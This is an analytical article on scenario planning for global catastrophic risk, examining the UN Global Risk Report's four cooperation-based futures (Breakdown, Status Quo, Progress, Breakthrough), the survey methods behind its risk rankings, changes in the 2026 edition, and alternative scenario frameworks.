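# Scenario Planning for Global Catastrophic Risk: Futures Arranged by Level of International Cooperation

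## Scenario planning and global catastrophic risk: terms and origins

Scenario planning is a method in which analysts write a few contrasting accounts of how events could unfold, then ask what each would require of today's decision-makers. Companies, armed forces and governments use it when they cannot forecast confidently. Some analysts apply it to global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event or process that would seriously harm a large part of humanity, and arrange their scenarios by level of international cooperation. These range from a world where states have stopped working together on shared dangers to one where they do so quickly and well. The analysts then examine how a disaster would unfold in each scenario. The United Nations (2025) did this in its *Global Risk Report 2024*, with four futures to 2050 named Breakdown, Status Quo, Progress and Breakthrough.

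### Scenarios, forecasts and war games

A scenario is a description of one possible future and how it comes about, offered without a claim that it is the most likely. The American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined it as an imagined chain of events that an analyst builds to draw attention to causes and to the moments when somebody has a decision to make. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) still uses their definition. A description of the world in 2050 with no account of the years leading up to it would not meet that definition.

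A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can show it to be wrong. A probability estimate is a number attached to a defined event over a defined period, such as a 5 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people before 2050. A planner can use that number to decide how much weight to give the event, but not to learn how hospitals, borders and vaccine factories would fare. A scenario describes those effects without giving a probability. It is therefore a mistake to assign each of four scenarios a 25 per cent chance, because the set does not cover everything that could happen and its writers have not estimated how likely each scenario is. Detail makes this mistake more tempting. Each event added to a storyline, the written narrative of a scenario, makes it more vivid but also less probable, since the chance that A and B both happen can never exceed the chance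 of A alone.

In a war game, people play governments or commanders, make moves against one another and accept an umpire's ruling on the results, so nobody writes the ending in advance. A scenario's author controls every side, which makes a scenario cheaper to produce and easier to compare with others, but no opponent can make a move the author had not thought of. The briefing that opens a war game is usually a short scenario.

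Scenarios also differ in where they start. Exploratory scenarios begin from the present and explore what could happen, such as how warm the world might become if states dropped their emissions pledges. Normative scenarios begin from a desired future and set out how to get there, often by working backwards from the goal, which planners call backcasting. A normative climate scenario would set out what states would have to do, and by when, to hold warming to 1.5°C. The United Nations blurs this distinction in its work. Its four futures are exploratory in form, and it says they are not predictions, but it also asks which of them the world will "choose" and clearly favours one.

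### Kahn, Shell and the tests of a good scenario

Kahn developed the technique in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. He studied there how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. Two nuclear powers had never fought such a war, so there were no past cases from which to estimate its frequency, and a step-by-step story was one of the few ways to reason about it. Most global catastrophic risks pose the same problem. Specialists call it deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

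The oil company Shell made the method prominent in business in the early 1970s. Its planning group wrote a range of futures, from one in which producer states restricted the supply of oil to one in which no crisis came and growth continued. Abdelwahed and colleagues recount that Shell's leadership had already worked through the disruption storyline when the embargo arrived in October 1973. The planners had prepared for a shortage by considering producers' revenues and oil supply, but they had not written about the war between Egypt and Israel that led to the embargo. A single success, which people remember because it succeeded, is also weak evidence that the method works in general.

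Analysts usually judge a scenario by four criteria, which Abdelwahed and colleagues collect from the planning literature. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen. It need not be likely, and planners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. It should also be internally consistent, so that its parts support one another. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate a breach with an invented, simplified version of the Shell case, in which a cartel of oil producers imposes an embargo and then splits while the embargo stays in force. Each event is possible when it occurs, but a divided cartel cannot enforce an embargo, and a reader can see the fault only by reading the whole sequence. A scenario should be relevant to the decision at hand, so its relevance depends on the audience. A future that is useful to a shipping company may not interest a health ministry. Finally,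 a scenario should be challenging, meaning that it upsets what the organisation conventionally expects. Shell conventionally expected a "surprise-free" future, in which nothing disturbed present trends.

Scenarios that challenge readers' expectations tend to seem less plausible. A storyline surprising enough to be worth reading will seem impossible to some readers, and planners have no agreed measure for deciding who is right.

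The scenarios in a set should also be differentiated, meaning they differ in structure and are more than variations on one base case. High, medium and low versions of the same growth path would fail this criterion. Scenarios arranged along a single scale, such as cooperation, are the most at risk of failing it, because they differ mainly in the level of one variable.

### Catastrophic, existential and global risks

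Specialists use "catastrophic" more strictly than most people do. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, defines global catastrophic risks as events that could lead to disaster on a scale that governments and the private sector together could not control. The disaster must involve the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or a change in humanity's future course, with recovery still possible. The note defines existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The two categories are strictly separate, because only the first allows for recovery, but it is simpler, and loses little, to treat existential risk as the extreme case of global catastrophic risk.

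Ten per cent of humanity, the threshold for a global catastrophe, is now about 800 million people. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1 per cent of the population, and that a global catastrophe would have to be at least 100 times larger. That multiple fits the lower estimate, but 800 million is only about 40 times the higher one.

The 10 per cent threshold is admittedly arbitrary. Other researchers prefer 25 per cent, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply within years or decades, to set apart disasters that have no historical precedent. Critics of the 10 per cent definition object that it doesn't specify the period over which to count the damage, and that it overlooks the wider social and ecological harm that can make a later catastrophe more likely.

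Stauffer and colleagues used an expert survey to identify 10 hazards, from a UN catalogue of 302, that could escalate to global scale, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and international armed conflict. They added climate change and artificial intelligence as processes that could create or amplify other hazards. They criticise earlier work for focusing on end states and neglecting how a hazard escalates. That process of escalation is close to what Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to show.

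The *Global Risk Report 2024* has a much broader scope. It acknowledges that the United Nations has no official definition of a global risk and defines one as any event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet". This definition specifies no death toll and does not require the damage to exceed anyone's capacity to respond. Because it includes conditions as well as events, it also covers existing problems such as rising inequality. The list of 28 risks that the UN gave its survey respondents includes both a widespread debt crisis and weapons of mass destruction.

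One argument for the looser wording is that it covers cascades, in which one risk causes or worsens others. A debt crisis, for example, may weaken the states that would have to contain a pandemic, and an analyst who admits only hazards that could kill 800 million people by themselves will miss this. However, a finding about "global risks" may have no bearing on catastrophe in the specialists' sense. The UN's disaster office, which published the stricter definition in 2023, also gave core support to the later report, so the looser wording was probably deliberate.

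### From two futures to four

Both the briefing note and the risk report grew out of the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). In 2020 the UN's member states marked the organisation's seventy-fifth anniversary by asking the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for recommendations, and *Our Common Agenda* was his response. He called for an effort to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and proposed that the UN regularly issue a "Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report". He also told readers they faced a choice between two futures, "a breakdown or a breakthrough".

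When Guterres launched the document on 10 September 2021, the United Nations (2021) summarised the two futures in a news story. In the breakdown, rich countries hoard vaccines, COVID-19 mutates endlessly and health systems cannot cope. Rising heat and extreme weather make the planet uninhabitable and leave a million species on the brink of extinction. People lose jobs and rights, and governments violently repress their protests. In the breakthrough, countries share vaccines equitably, decarbonise their economies, limit warming and support the countries that it hits hardest. An international system moves fast to protect everyone in an emergency, and all countries trust the UN as the place to organise that response.

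*The facts* (2021), by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, gives figures for the climate part of this contrast, some of which come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the Potsdam Institute rather than Guterres's document. Warming by 2100 reaches 4.4°C in the breakdown and 1.5°C in the breakthrough. Sea levels rise by up to 1.01 metres in the breakdown and up to 0.55 metres in the breakthrough. UNA-UK also gives a figure that belongs to neither future, 2.7°C of warming if countries met the pledges they had already made.

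A pair of futures leaves out the middle path. Guterres wrote in the United Nations text that business as usual would risk breakdown, which left his readers no third course. This suits a call to action, and he presented the document as one, describing it as "an agenda of action" and, in a speech, as his vision of a path towards "the breakthrough scenario". It is weak as analysis, because a reader who has to choose between a dreadful future and a desirable one has nothing to weigh.

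Others had paired breakdown with breakthrough before he did. Local Trust's *Our COVID future*, a set of pandemic scenarios from May 2020, judged the risk of breakdown to be high and urged readers to work together for a breakthrough in which the capacity for collective action grows. It is unclear whether the UN's drafters had it in mind.

The United Nations carried out the proposal for a risk report with the *Global Risk Report 2024*, which keeps the names "breakdown" and "breakthrough" for the ends of a scale and adds two futures between them. Business as usual, which in 2021 was presented as leading to breakdown, is now a separate scenario. The executive summary retains traces of the older framing, because it presents the world's choice as breakdown, the status quo or breakthrough, and omits Progress.

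The scenarios are arranged by their level of joint action, the UN's term for governments, companies and civil society acting together on a risk. In Breakdown, joint action is collapsing, and the loss of major ice shelves leads to floods, famine and chaotic migration. In Status Quo, joint action remains uncoordinated, and a viral disinformation video shows a country preparing for war against an ally, which deepens distrust between states. In Progress, governments have learned from COVID-19 and together limit the spread of a new pandemic, though wealthier countries get most of the benefits. In Breakthrough, governments and companies resolve a worldwide cybersecurity breakdown within hours, and their success leads to closer collaboration on energy, health and farming.

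Only Breakdown describes anything like a global catastrophe by the 10 per cent threshold, and its published storyline includes no death toll, so readers cannot check whether it meets that threshold. In Progress and Breakthrough, people contain the danger. Status Quo ends with a world more exposed to pandemics and large-scale conflict, but not yet struck by either.

The year in the report's title is when the UN ran the survey behind it, from February to May 2024. Guterres acknowledges in the preface that circumstances have changed since then. *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, a statement from the Independent Panel, the international pandemic preparedness panel that Helen Clark co-chairs, gives the release date as 3 July 2025. *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks in 2025-2031*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development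 (IISD), confirms the month. The survey answers were therefore more than a year old when the UN released the scenarios.

A second edition followed on 15 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), large-scale war had risen 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expect each risk, the largest rise, and 36 per cent of respondents expected it within one year. The United Nations reports on its page for the new edition that biorisks and new pandemics fell more in perceived importance than any other risk. The choice of hazards in the four scenarios reflects what respondents feared in the spring of 2024. The lead hazard, the risk that opens and dominates a scenario, is a pandemic in Progress and is not war in any of the four.

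## How a survey selects the risks

UN officials and academics drew up a list of 28 risks, and some 1,100 people rated them in an online survey. The UN's scenario writers then took their four lead hazards from the results, or at least from one interpretation of them. A risk that dropped out along the way had little chance of leading a scenario, however dangerous it was.

### From 40 reports to 28 risks

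The United Nations began by reviewing more than 40 risk reports from governments, companies and civil society, which yielded over 100 candidate risks. Researchers at the University of Denver's Pardee Center for International Futures then defined each risk, read the literature on its causes and effects, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and considered its wider impact. A risk made the shortlist if its probability was "non-negligible" and it would do significant harm to both people and ecosystems. More than 20 specialists from across the UN system reviewed the shortlist in consultations between December 2023 and February 2024, and two committees of senior officials endorsed the final 28.

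Seven of the 28 risks are political, six environmental, six societal, five economic and four technological. The list mixes events, such as a new pandemic, with trends, such as a rise in inequalities, and failures to act, such as inaction on climate change. Some entries overlap. The UN defines biorisks as outbreaks of disease of natural, accidental or deliberate origin, so every new pandemic is also a biorisk. Other definitions are very wide. "Geopolitical tensions" covers significant changes in power, alliances and strategic interests among nations, which would include a peaceful realignment.

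The Pardee Center's likelihood estimates are the closest thing in the process to expert probabilities. The UN used them to shorten the list of risks but left them out of its report, so readers cannot compare them with the survey answers. In the questionnaire, the United Nations (2024) told respondents that the list was not meant to be comprehensive and invited them to name up to three missing risks, but the published results do not include their suggestions.

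### Who answered

According to the National University of Singapore's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025), the university's Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk led the survey's design and carried out the analysis. The analysts kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses. They dropped 511 people who had completed less than 53 per cent of the questions after the personal details, 144 who had not consented to take part, 14 whose stakeholder group was ambiguous, and 6 duplicate replies from member states, leaving one per state.

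Risk experts and academics made up 39.2 per cent of the final sample and civil society organisations 34.8 per cent. The sample also included 106 people from the private sector, 86 United Nations staff and 83 official replies from member states, so 110 of the 193 members are missing. Europe and Northern America supplied 514 respondents, or 46.3 per cent, although only about a seventh of the world's people live there. Central and Southern Asia, home to about a quarter of humanity, supplied 79. The UN describes no weighting to correct for this. It publishes a top ten for each region, and the one for Oceania is based on 27 respondents. KeAi's *Asian perspectives on global risks* announces a webinar, opened by the Singapore institute's director, on whether the results capture the realities of Southeast Asia and of Asia more broadly.

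How the UN recruited respondents matters more than where they live. It approached people through academic and professional networks, civil society groups with consultative status at the UN, and companies in the UN Global Compact, its corporate membership scheme. People with these ties may well think better of multilateral institutions than others do, and the survey asked them how capable those institutions are and which kind of action works best. Respondents did not need specialist knowledge of any risk. The UN does not say how many people it invited, so the response rate is unknown.

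### Importance and preparedness

Each respondent gave all 28 risks two ratings from 1 to 7, one for the likelihood that the risk would harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and one for its severity if it did occur. The United Nations' *Risk Explorer*, an interactive page of results, defines importance as likelihood multiplied by severity, so the maximum score is 49. Inaction on climate change ranked first with 37.2, equivalent to about 6.1 on both scales. A space-based event, such as a solar storm or an asteroid impact, ranked last with 23.4, or about 4.8 on both.

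The scores in the middle of the table are close together. Large-scale war ranks 10th with 32.6, and AI and frontier technologies rank 17th with 31.0, only 1.6 points lower. The UN publishes no margins of error, and a slightly different sample could easily have changed the order of these risks.

Multiplying likelihood by severity is a poor way to score catastrophic risks. An unlikely event rated 2 for likelihood and 7, the maximum, for severity scores 14, less than the 16 for a risk rated 4 on both scales. An event with an average likelihood of 3 could score at most 21, which would place it below all 28 risks in the published ranking. The severity scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who gives 7 to a disaster that kills 20 million people cannot rate one that kills 800 million any higher.

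Risks already under way rank high on this measure because their likelihood is close to certain. Respondents most often described five risks as currently occurring: misinformation and disinformation (84 per cent), rising inequalities (77), geopolitical tensions (76), inaction on climate change (70) and large-scale pollution (64). All five are in the top seven for importance. The ranking is therefore partly a list of current problems, which matters for planners looking for rare disasters.

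Preparedness is the average of three ratings, also from 1 to 7, of how able multilateral institutions are to identify a risk in advance, reduce its likelihood and mitigate its effects. The ratings do not cover national health services, armies or companies. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent only five risks to rate for preparedness, so each risk's average comes from about 200 people at most. Respondents rated institutions higher on identifying risks (4.7 on average) than on reducing their likelihood or mitigating their effects (4.1 each).

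The three ratings for a breakdown in cybersecurity are 4.1, 3.7 and 3.9, which average 3.9, the figure the United Nations prints. The ratings for misinformation and disinformation, which the list treats as one risk, are 4.3, 3.4 and 3.8. These average 3.83, but the printed figure is 4.0. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since even the largest values that round to those ratings would average less than 3.9. The 4.0 may be a misprint, or the analysts may have averaged over different sets of people where some answered "don't know". At 3.83, misinformation would be the second-least-prepared risk instead of the fourth, which would strengthen the UN's case for treating it as the most serious gap.

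### A map of connections

The survey also asked respondents to name, for each of their five assigned risks, the other risk most likely to cause it, the one that would worsen it most, and the one most likely to follow from it. The analysts turned these answers into a network, with risks as nodes and the connections people named as links. They then ranked the risks by "connection strength". The UN does not explain how it calculated this figure, but the figure probably counts how often respondents named a risk's main links.

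Geopolitical tensions came first with 155, followed by inaction on climate change with 143 and biorisks with 125. Large-scale war was a distant fourth with 87. The rest of the top ten were the erosion of state sovereignty, rising inequalities, misinformation, the collapse of social cohesion, a global financial crisis and a breakdown in cybersecurity. The strongest link was between geopolitical tensions and large-scale war.

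This kind of network records what people believe about causes. Respondents had to pick one risk from a menu, which favours broad and familiar entries, and geopolitical tensions is one of the broadest. The ranking also depends on the measure. The UN sizes each node on the network map by its centrality, i.e. how connected it is to the others. The mass movement of people is among the most central risks, but it is not in the top ten by connection strength.

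### Eleven Global Vulnerabilities

To find the gaps that matter most, the UN plotted importance against lack of preparedness and shaded the corner where both are high. It calls the 11 risks in that corner Global Vulnerabilities. Misinformation stands alone, and the other ten fall into three clusters:

- natural resource shortages, natural hazards, biodiversity decline and large-scale pollution (environmental)
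- a new pandemic, biorisks and the mass movement of people (societal)
- a breakdown in cybersecurity, AI and frontier technologies, and technology-driven power concentration (technological).

Inaction on climate change, the most important risk, is absent because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk, with a preparedness score of 4.8.

The United Nations states no cut-off for importance or preparedness, and the printed scores do not fit a consistent one. The proliferation of non-state actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups, scores 30.8 for importance and 3.9 for preparedness. Technology-driven power concentration scores 30.8 and 4.1. Respondents therefore rated the two risks equally important and institutions less prepared for non-state actors, yet only power concentration is a Global Vulnerability. Large-scale war scores 32.6 for importance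 and biorisks 32.3, and both score 4.3 for preparedness, but only biorisks are classed as a Global Vulnerability.

In a note to the map, the UN describes vulnerability as a product of the two scores but gives no formula. One natural formula multiplies importance by 7, the maximum score, minus preparedness. This ranks non-state actors third and large-scale war eleventh, while biorisks and large-scale pollution drop off the list. The scores around eleventh place are too close to rank reliably from rounded figures, so large-scale war may or may not belong on the list. But it missed by very little, and its exclusion probably had as much to do with the decision about where to shade the map as with the respondents' answers.

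### Preferred responses and barriers

Respondents could choose up to two forms of action that would best address each of their assigned risks. Joint action by several governments received 2,802 mentions across the 28 risks, and the next most popular option received 1,577. The UN calls this result overwhelming. Multi-government action accounts for 28 per cent of all mentions, but because people could give two answers, respondents chose it in at least half of the individual assessments. Joint action by governments with civil society, and by governments with companies, also ranked near the top.

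Respondents favoured multi-government action most for large-scale war, geopolitical tensions and weapons of mass destruction. They looked to governments and companies working together for a supply chain collapse, and put national governments among the most effective actors for rising inequalities and the mass movement of people. These opinions about who should act, from people the UN found through its own networks, are the survey's main support for arranging the scenarios by joint action, but they are not evidence that joint action has worked better in past crises.

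When asked what stands in the way, again with up to two answers per risk, respondents most often named weak governance or coordination (1,568 mentions), a lack of political consensus (1,388) and a lack of trust and accountability (1,026). Incorrect prioritisation of risks (871) and inadequate data and information (823) came next. The questionnaire split money into two answers, "inadequate funding resources" (640) and "insufficient finance options" (403), which makes it look like a minor obstacle in this ranking. Together they received 1,043 mentions, slightly more than trust and accountability, although some people may have chosen both.

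The barriers to addressing misinformation differed from those for the other leading risks. The main ones were gaps in data, accountability and communication channels, whereas a lack of political consensus most hindered action on geopolitical tensions, inequalities, war and migration.

### From the survey to the lead hazards

The United Nations gives two accounts of how the survey led to the scenarios. In the main text, each scenario features a risk from one part of the Global Vulnerabilities. In the methodological annex, the scenarios "are based on the top 10 risks by interconnectedness". The four lead hazards fit the first account but not the second, as the scores below show. The scores include geopolitical tensions and large-scale war for comparison.

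| Risk | Importance (rank) | Preparedness | Connection strength | Global Vulnerability | Scenario it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 35.0 (4th) | 4.4 | Outside top ten | Yes | Breakdown |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 (3rd) | 4.0 as printed | 82 | Yes | Status Quo |
| New pandemic | 32.1 (12th) | 4.2 | Outside top ten | Yes | Progress |
| Breakdown in cybersecurity | 31.7 (14th) | 3.9 | 77 | Yes | Breakthrough |
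| Geopolitical tensions | 34.5 (7th) | 4.6 | 155 | No | None |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 (10th) | 4.3 | 87 | No | None |

Natural hazards and a new pandemic are both missing from the published top ten, but they appear in the column beside it, which lists the risks that the top ten set off. Natural hazards are listed there as a result of inaction on climate change. A new pandemic is also a biorisk by the UN's own definition, and biorisks rank third. The scenario writers may therefore have started from the most connected risks and then chosen something more concrete that those risks set off. That would be a reasonable way to find an opening event, since inaction on climate change, unlike the collapse of an ice shelf, has no start date. However, the UN does not describe this step, and the annex as written does not match the results.

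Geopolitical tensions, by some distance the most connected risk, may be absent because they are close to the opposite of joint action, which already varies between scenarios. Including them as a hazard as well would count them twice. This explanation does not apply to war, which could occur at several levels of cooperation. War also has a higher connection strength than misinformation or cybersecurity. Respondents in 2024 considered war important, and 34 per cent expected it to do significant harm to much of humanity within one to seven years.

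### The 2026 survey

For the second edition, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries, up from 1,111 in 136 countries for the first. Political risks had become central. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News article carried by allAfrica, reports that large-scale war was the only risk in the top six on all four measures (importance, imminence, connectedness and lack of preparedness). War and geopolitical tensions were in the top ten in all seven regions.

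UN News reports that war climbed 16 places but does not say in which ranking. Xinhua specifies that the rise is in imminence, or how soon respondents expect the harm, and the 2024 results confirm this. War was then 10th in importance, 4th in connection strength and 14th among the risks for which institutions were least prepared, so it could not have risen 16 places on any of those measures. The UN News headline is also misleading, because respondents still rate inaction on climate change as the most important risk.

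Other risks also moved considerably in the imminence ranking. Xinhua reports that a global financial crisis and a supply chain collapse each rose 12 places, and a breakdown in cybersecurity rose 7. Biodiversity decline fell 17 places, large-scale pollution 10, and natural resource shortages and biorisks 8 each. Biorisks and new pandemics fell furthest in the importance ranking, and both dropped out of the top ten in every region.

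Concern about AI and other frontier technologies, and about the power they concentrate, rose sharply. In 2024 AI ranked 17th in importance, though more respondents expected harm from it within one to seven years (42 per cent) than from any other risk. By 2026 AI risks had entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Respondents placed all four technological risks between 22nd and 27th out of 28 for preparedness. The 2024 definition of the AI risk lists inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples but does not mention a loss of human control over AI systems, so a high score may reflect worry about any of several different problems.

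Some of the change between editions may come from the survey itself. The UN has not said that the same people answered in 2024 and 2026, and even a modest change in who takes part could reorder risks with such similar scores. The widely quoted finding that 36 per cent of respondents expect large-scale war within one year has no 2024 equivalent, because that year's questionnaire offered "currently occurring" and "in 1-7 years" with nothing in between. UN News reports that the survey identified 705 connections between risks. Only 756 links from one risk to another are possible among 28 risks, so more than nine in ten of them were drawn by at least one respondent. The existence of a connection on the map therefore means very little, and only its strength is informative.

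The second edition does not appear to update the four scenarios. The United Nations' website for the first edition, the *UN Global Risk Report*, lists them among six key findings. None of the six findings it lists for 2026 concerns scenarios, and neither UN News nor Xinhua mentions any. These omissions are strong evidence but not proof, because summaries can leave things out.

### What perceptions measure

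The United Nations defends its use of perceptions by arguing that they shape priorities and decide which policies win support. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What three major risk reports tell us about the world's risk landscape* takes a similar view. It compares the UN's stakeholder survey with a public poll in 147 countries and an expert analysis, and treats the differences between them as a strength. Surveying perceptions is sensible for some purposes, such as learning whether governments and civil society would back a new treaty, or whether people who work with multilateral institutions trust those institutions to cope with a cyber failure.

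A survey is a much weaker guide to how dangerous a risk is. If 36 per cent of respondents expect a large-scale war within a year, it does not follow that war has a 36 per cent probability. The UN's definition of large-scale war also includes conflicts inside a single country, so two respondents who expect one may have different events in mind. The form of the question affects the answer too. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 1,300 experts, a sample about as large as the UN's. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026 Appendix B* (2026), each expert picked the one risk out of 33 that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and the ranking for the current year is based on the number of times each risk was picked. A risk that every expert placed second would score zero in this ranking but could come first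 in the UN survey.

Nothing in the UN's findings suggests that a new pandemic became less likely or less deadly between 2024 and 2026. The UN attributes pandemics' fall in the survey to a shift in attention over the six years since COVID-19. allAfrica carries a related warning from the report that environmental risks have become less visible without becoming less dangerous, and may lose funding as a result. Scenario writers who choose hazards by survey are subject to the same shifts in attention. With the 2026 answers, the UN's writers would very probably have counted large-scale war as a Global Vulnerability and might have dropped the pandemic, which would have given readers a different set of futures to prepare for.

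## The cooperation axis and its alternatives

Two things change from each UN scenario to the next: the lead hazard and the level of joint action. The four futures are ordered by joint action, from collapsed to strong, and this scale is the cooperation axis. The United Nations calls it the "degree of joint action" in its report and the "level of joint action" on a companion web page, the *UN Global Risk Report scenarios*.

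### What the UN's scale measures

Each scenario opens with a short label for the state of global cooperation. In Breakdown it is "fragmented and collapsing", in Status Quo "unchanged and uncoordinated", in Progress "improved", and in Breakthrough "strong and accelerating".

Some of these labels describe how much joint action there is ("fragmented", "uncoordinated" and "strong"), while others describe how it is changing ("collapsing", "unchanged", "improved" and "accelerating"). Readers cannot infer one from the other, since an alliance may be strong but weakening, or weak but growing fast. "Improved" doesn't specify a level, and the UN doesn't name a baseline year, so readers cannot tell how much joint action Progress assumes.

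The Status Quo label also fits its storyline badly. Joint action is supposedly unchanged, yet the structures of cooperation are already weakening and "disintegrate more rapidly" once the disinformation video spreads. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) notes that a status quo can mean that the state of the world stays the same, that its trends continue, or that the trends keep changing as they have been. The UN's label suggests the first meaning, but its storyline suggests the second. If cooperation was already declining in 2024, a continued trend would leave the world with less of it by 2050.

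The scale also combines forms of joint action that were separate in the UN's survey, such as cooperation among governments and cooperation between governments and companies. A world where governments worked closely with technology companies but hardly at all with one another would have no obvious place on the scale.

Cooperation is both a cause and a result in these scenarios. Breakdown begins with a multilateral system too strained to act and ends in "a total collapse of global cooperation". In Breakthrough, success brings the system more trust and legitimacy. Such feedback is plausible, but it moves a scenario along the axis over time, and the UN does not say which year each scenario's label describes.

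### Indicators that could separate the positions

The UN provides no numerical measure of joint action and no thresholds between the four positions, so an analyst in 2035 would have no agreed way to decide which scenario the world most resembled.

The storylines suggest some things to measure. One is treaty participation. Signatures are easy to count but can mislead, because states could abandon their climate commitments, as they "widely" do in Breakdown, without formally leaving any treaty. The share of members that met their latest obligations would be more informative. Another is data sharing, because countries stop exchanging information in Breakdown and exchange more in Breakthrough. Analysts could record how many states report a disease outbreak or a major cyberattack to the others within an agreed time. For funding, they could track the money that governments have actually paid into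 joint programmes, relative to world output.

Speed of joint response is probably the indicator closest to what the UN has in mind. In Breakthrough, countries and companies resolve the cyber failure "within hours", which is the nearest any of the published storylines comes to giving a figure for joint action. The indicator's weakness is that nobody can observe it until a crisis happens, although joint exercises could give an earlier indication.

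A simple rule might place the world in Breakdown if most indicators had fallen by a quarter since 2024 and in Breakthrough if most had doubled, with Status Quo and Progress in between. Those cut-offs are arbitrary, but publishing them gives critics a specific threshold to dispute, which a word like "improved" does not.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), produced with McKinsey, shows that cooperation can be measured. It tracks 41 metrics from 2012 to 2024 in five areas: trade and capital, innovation and technology, climate and natural capital, health, and peace and security. The analysts set each metric's 2020 value to 1 and, where they can, adjust for economic or population growth. In each area they average the metrics of cooperative action, such as trade flows, and separately average the outcomes, such as life expectancy. The area's score is the mean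 of these two averages, and the overall score is the mean of the five areas.

This method can hide a decline. If the action index in one area fell to 0.8 while the outcome index rose to 1.2, the area would still score 1. Something similar seems to have happened in health, where aid fell sharply but the score held steady, partly because people's health kept improving after the pandemic. Scenario writers have another reason to leave outcomes out of their measure. If longer lives count as cooperation, the claim that cooperation lengthens lives becomes true by definition.

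The result also depends on which metrics are used. The World Economic Forum found overall cooperation largely unchanged, helped by data flows and trade in services, which can grow without countries acting together on a shared danger. But peacekeeping activity, multilateral resolutions and health aid, the metrics closest to the UN's meaning of cooperation, were each more than 20 per cent lower at the end of 2024 than in 2019. By these three measures, the world moved along the cooperation axis towards Breakdown.

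### Scales, grids and trajectories

A single axis puts futures in order, so readers can easily remember them, place the present among them and see which direction counts as an improvement. It also suits an organisation that wants to discuss one policy lever, as the UN does with joint action.

The drawback is that any other difference between the scenarios is confounded with the level of cooperation. The UN changed the lead hazard at every level, so readers cannot separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of the hazard. Engineers might restore a failed computer network in hours, but no amount of cooperation could rebuild an ice shelf that fast, so part of the contrast between Breakdown and Breakthrough comes from the choice of disaster. The UN has a partial defence in Breakdown, where the ice shelves collapse because governments have abandoned their climate commitments, which makes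 the hazard itself a result of failed cooperation. The storylines do not trace the pandemic or the cyber failure to the level of cooperation, so this defence does not apply to them. Running one hazard through all four levels would isolate the effect of cooperation, while doing so for all four hazards would take 16 storylines.

With two axes, planners choose two uncertain drivers, take two extremes of each and combine them into four worlds. A world with the better value on both axes is better than one with the worse value on both, but the two mixed worlds can't be ranked against each other until someone decides which axis matters more. If neither axis has a clearly better end, the grid produces no ranking. The lack of a full ranking makes it harder for a writer to slip in a preferred answer, and readers have to consider combinations they might have ignored, such as rapid technological progress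 in a hostile world. The number of worlds doubles with each added axis, to 8 with three and 16 with four, so planners usually stop at two and leave out all other drivers.

A third structure sorts futures by the type of path they follow, such as decline, continuation or transformation. It keeps attention on timing and turning points, which a grid of end states can easily leave out. But its categories tend to overlap, because a single history can contain both a transformation and a collapse.

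### Where other scenario sets put cooperation

*Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, a paper on disaster reduction and the UN's development goals, sorts future worlds on a two-by-two grid. One axis shows whether humanity has crossed the planetary boundaries, limits on pressures such as climate change and freshwater use. The other runs from a world where catastrophic events are extremely unlikely to one where they have happened or soon will. The four worlds are Stable Earth, Global Collapse, Earth Under Uncertainty and Earth Under Threat. The paper counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills more than 10 million people or causes over $10 trillion of damage, a far lower threshold than the death of 10 per cent of humanity.

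This grid treats cooperation as an outcome rather than an axis. The paper assesses whether each world could still meet international targets, one of which is to enhance international cooperation. The grid's two axes overlap because climate change is both a planetary boundary and one of the paper's listed catastrophic risks, so a world that crosses the climate boundary moves along both. The paper accordingly predicts that both mixed worlds will drift towards Global Collapse if nothing changes, which means the grid partly shows how worlds develop over time.

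The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025) comes closer to the UN's subject. One axis is the geopolitical context, from stable and rules-based to volatile and fragmented, and the other is technology adoption, from fast and widespread to slow and concentrated. The stable worlds are Digitalized Order, where technology spreads fast, and Cautious Stability, where it spreads slowly. The volatile worlds are Tech-based Survival, where adoption is fast, and Geotech Spheres, where it is slow. The axes match the two trends that chief strategy officers named most often in a survey by the Forum, but only 25 officers answered. Climate is not an axis, and one of the 25 chose the green transition.

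Stability and cooperation are related but distinct. In Digitalized Order, the United States and China strike a "grand bargain" that makes their rivalry more predictable but does not end it, and world military spending levels off at about $2.7 trillion a year. Growth passes 4 per cent, yet wages become more unequal and disinformation continues to erode trust. In Geotech Spheres, where growth stalls or turns negative, labour markets become less polarised as companies bring jobs home. Readers could rank these worlds differently depending on whether they care more about growth or wage equality.

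In climate research, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways describe five ways societies could develop this century, assuming no new climate policies. Their axes are how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to warming. Four pathways are at the corners and the fifth is in the middle. Regional rivalry, the pathway where both tasks are hard, most closely resembles Breakdown. In it, nationalism revives, governments concentrate on their own security and food supplies, international institutions weaken, and poorer countries' economies grow slowly while their populations grow fast.

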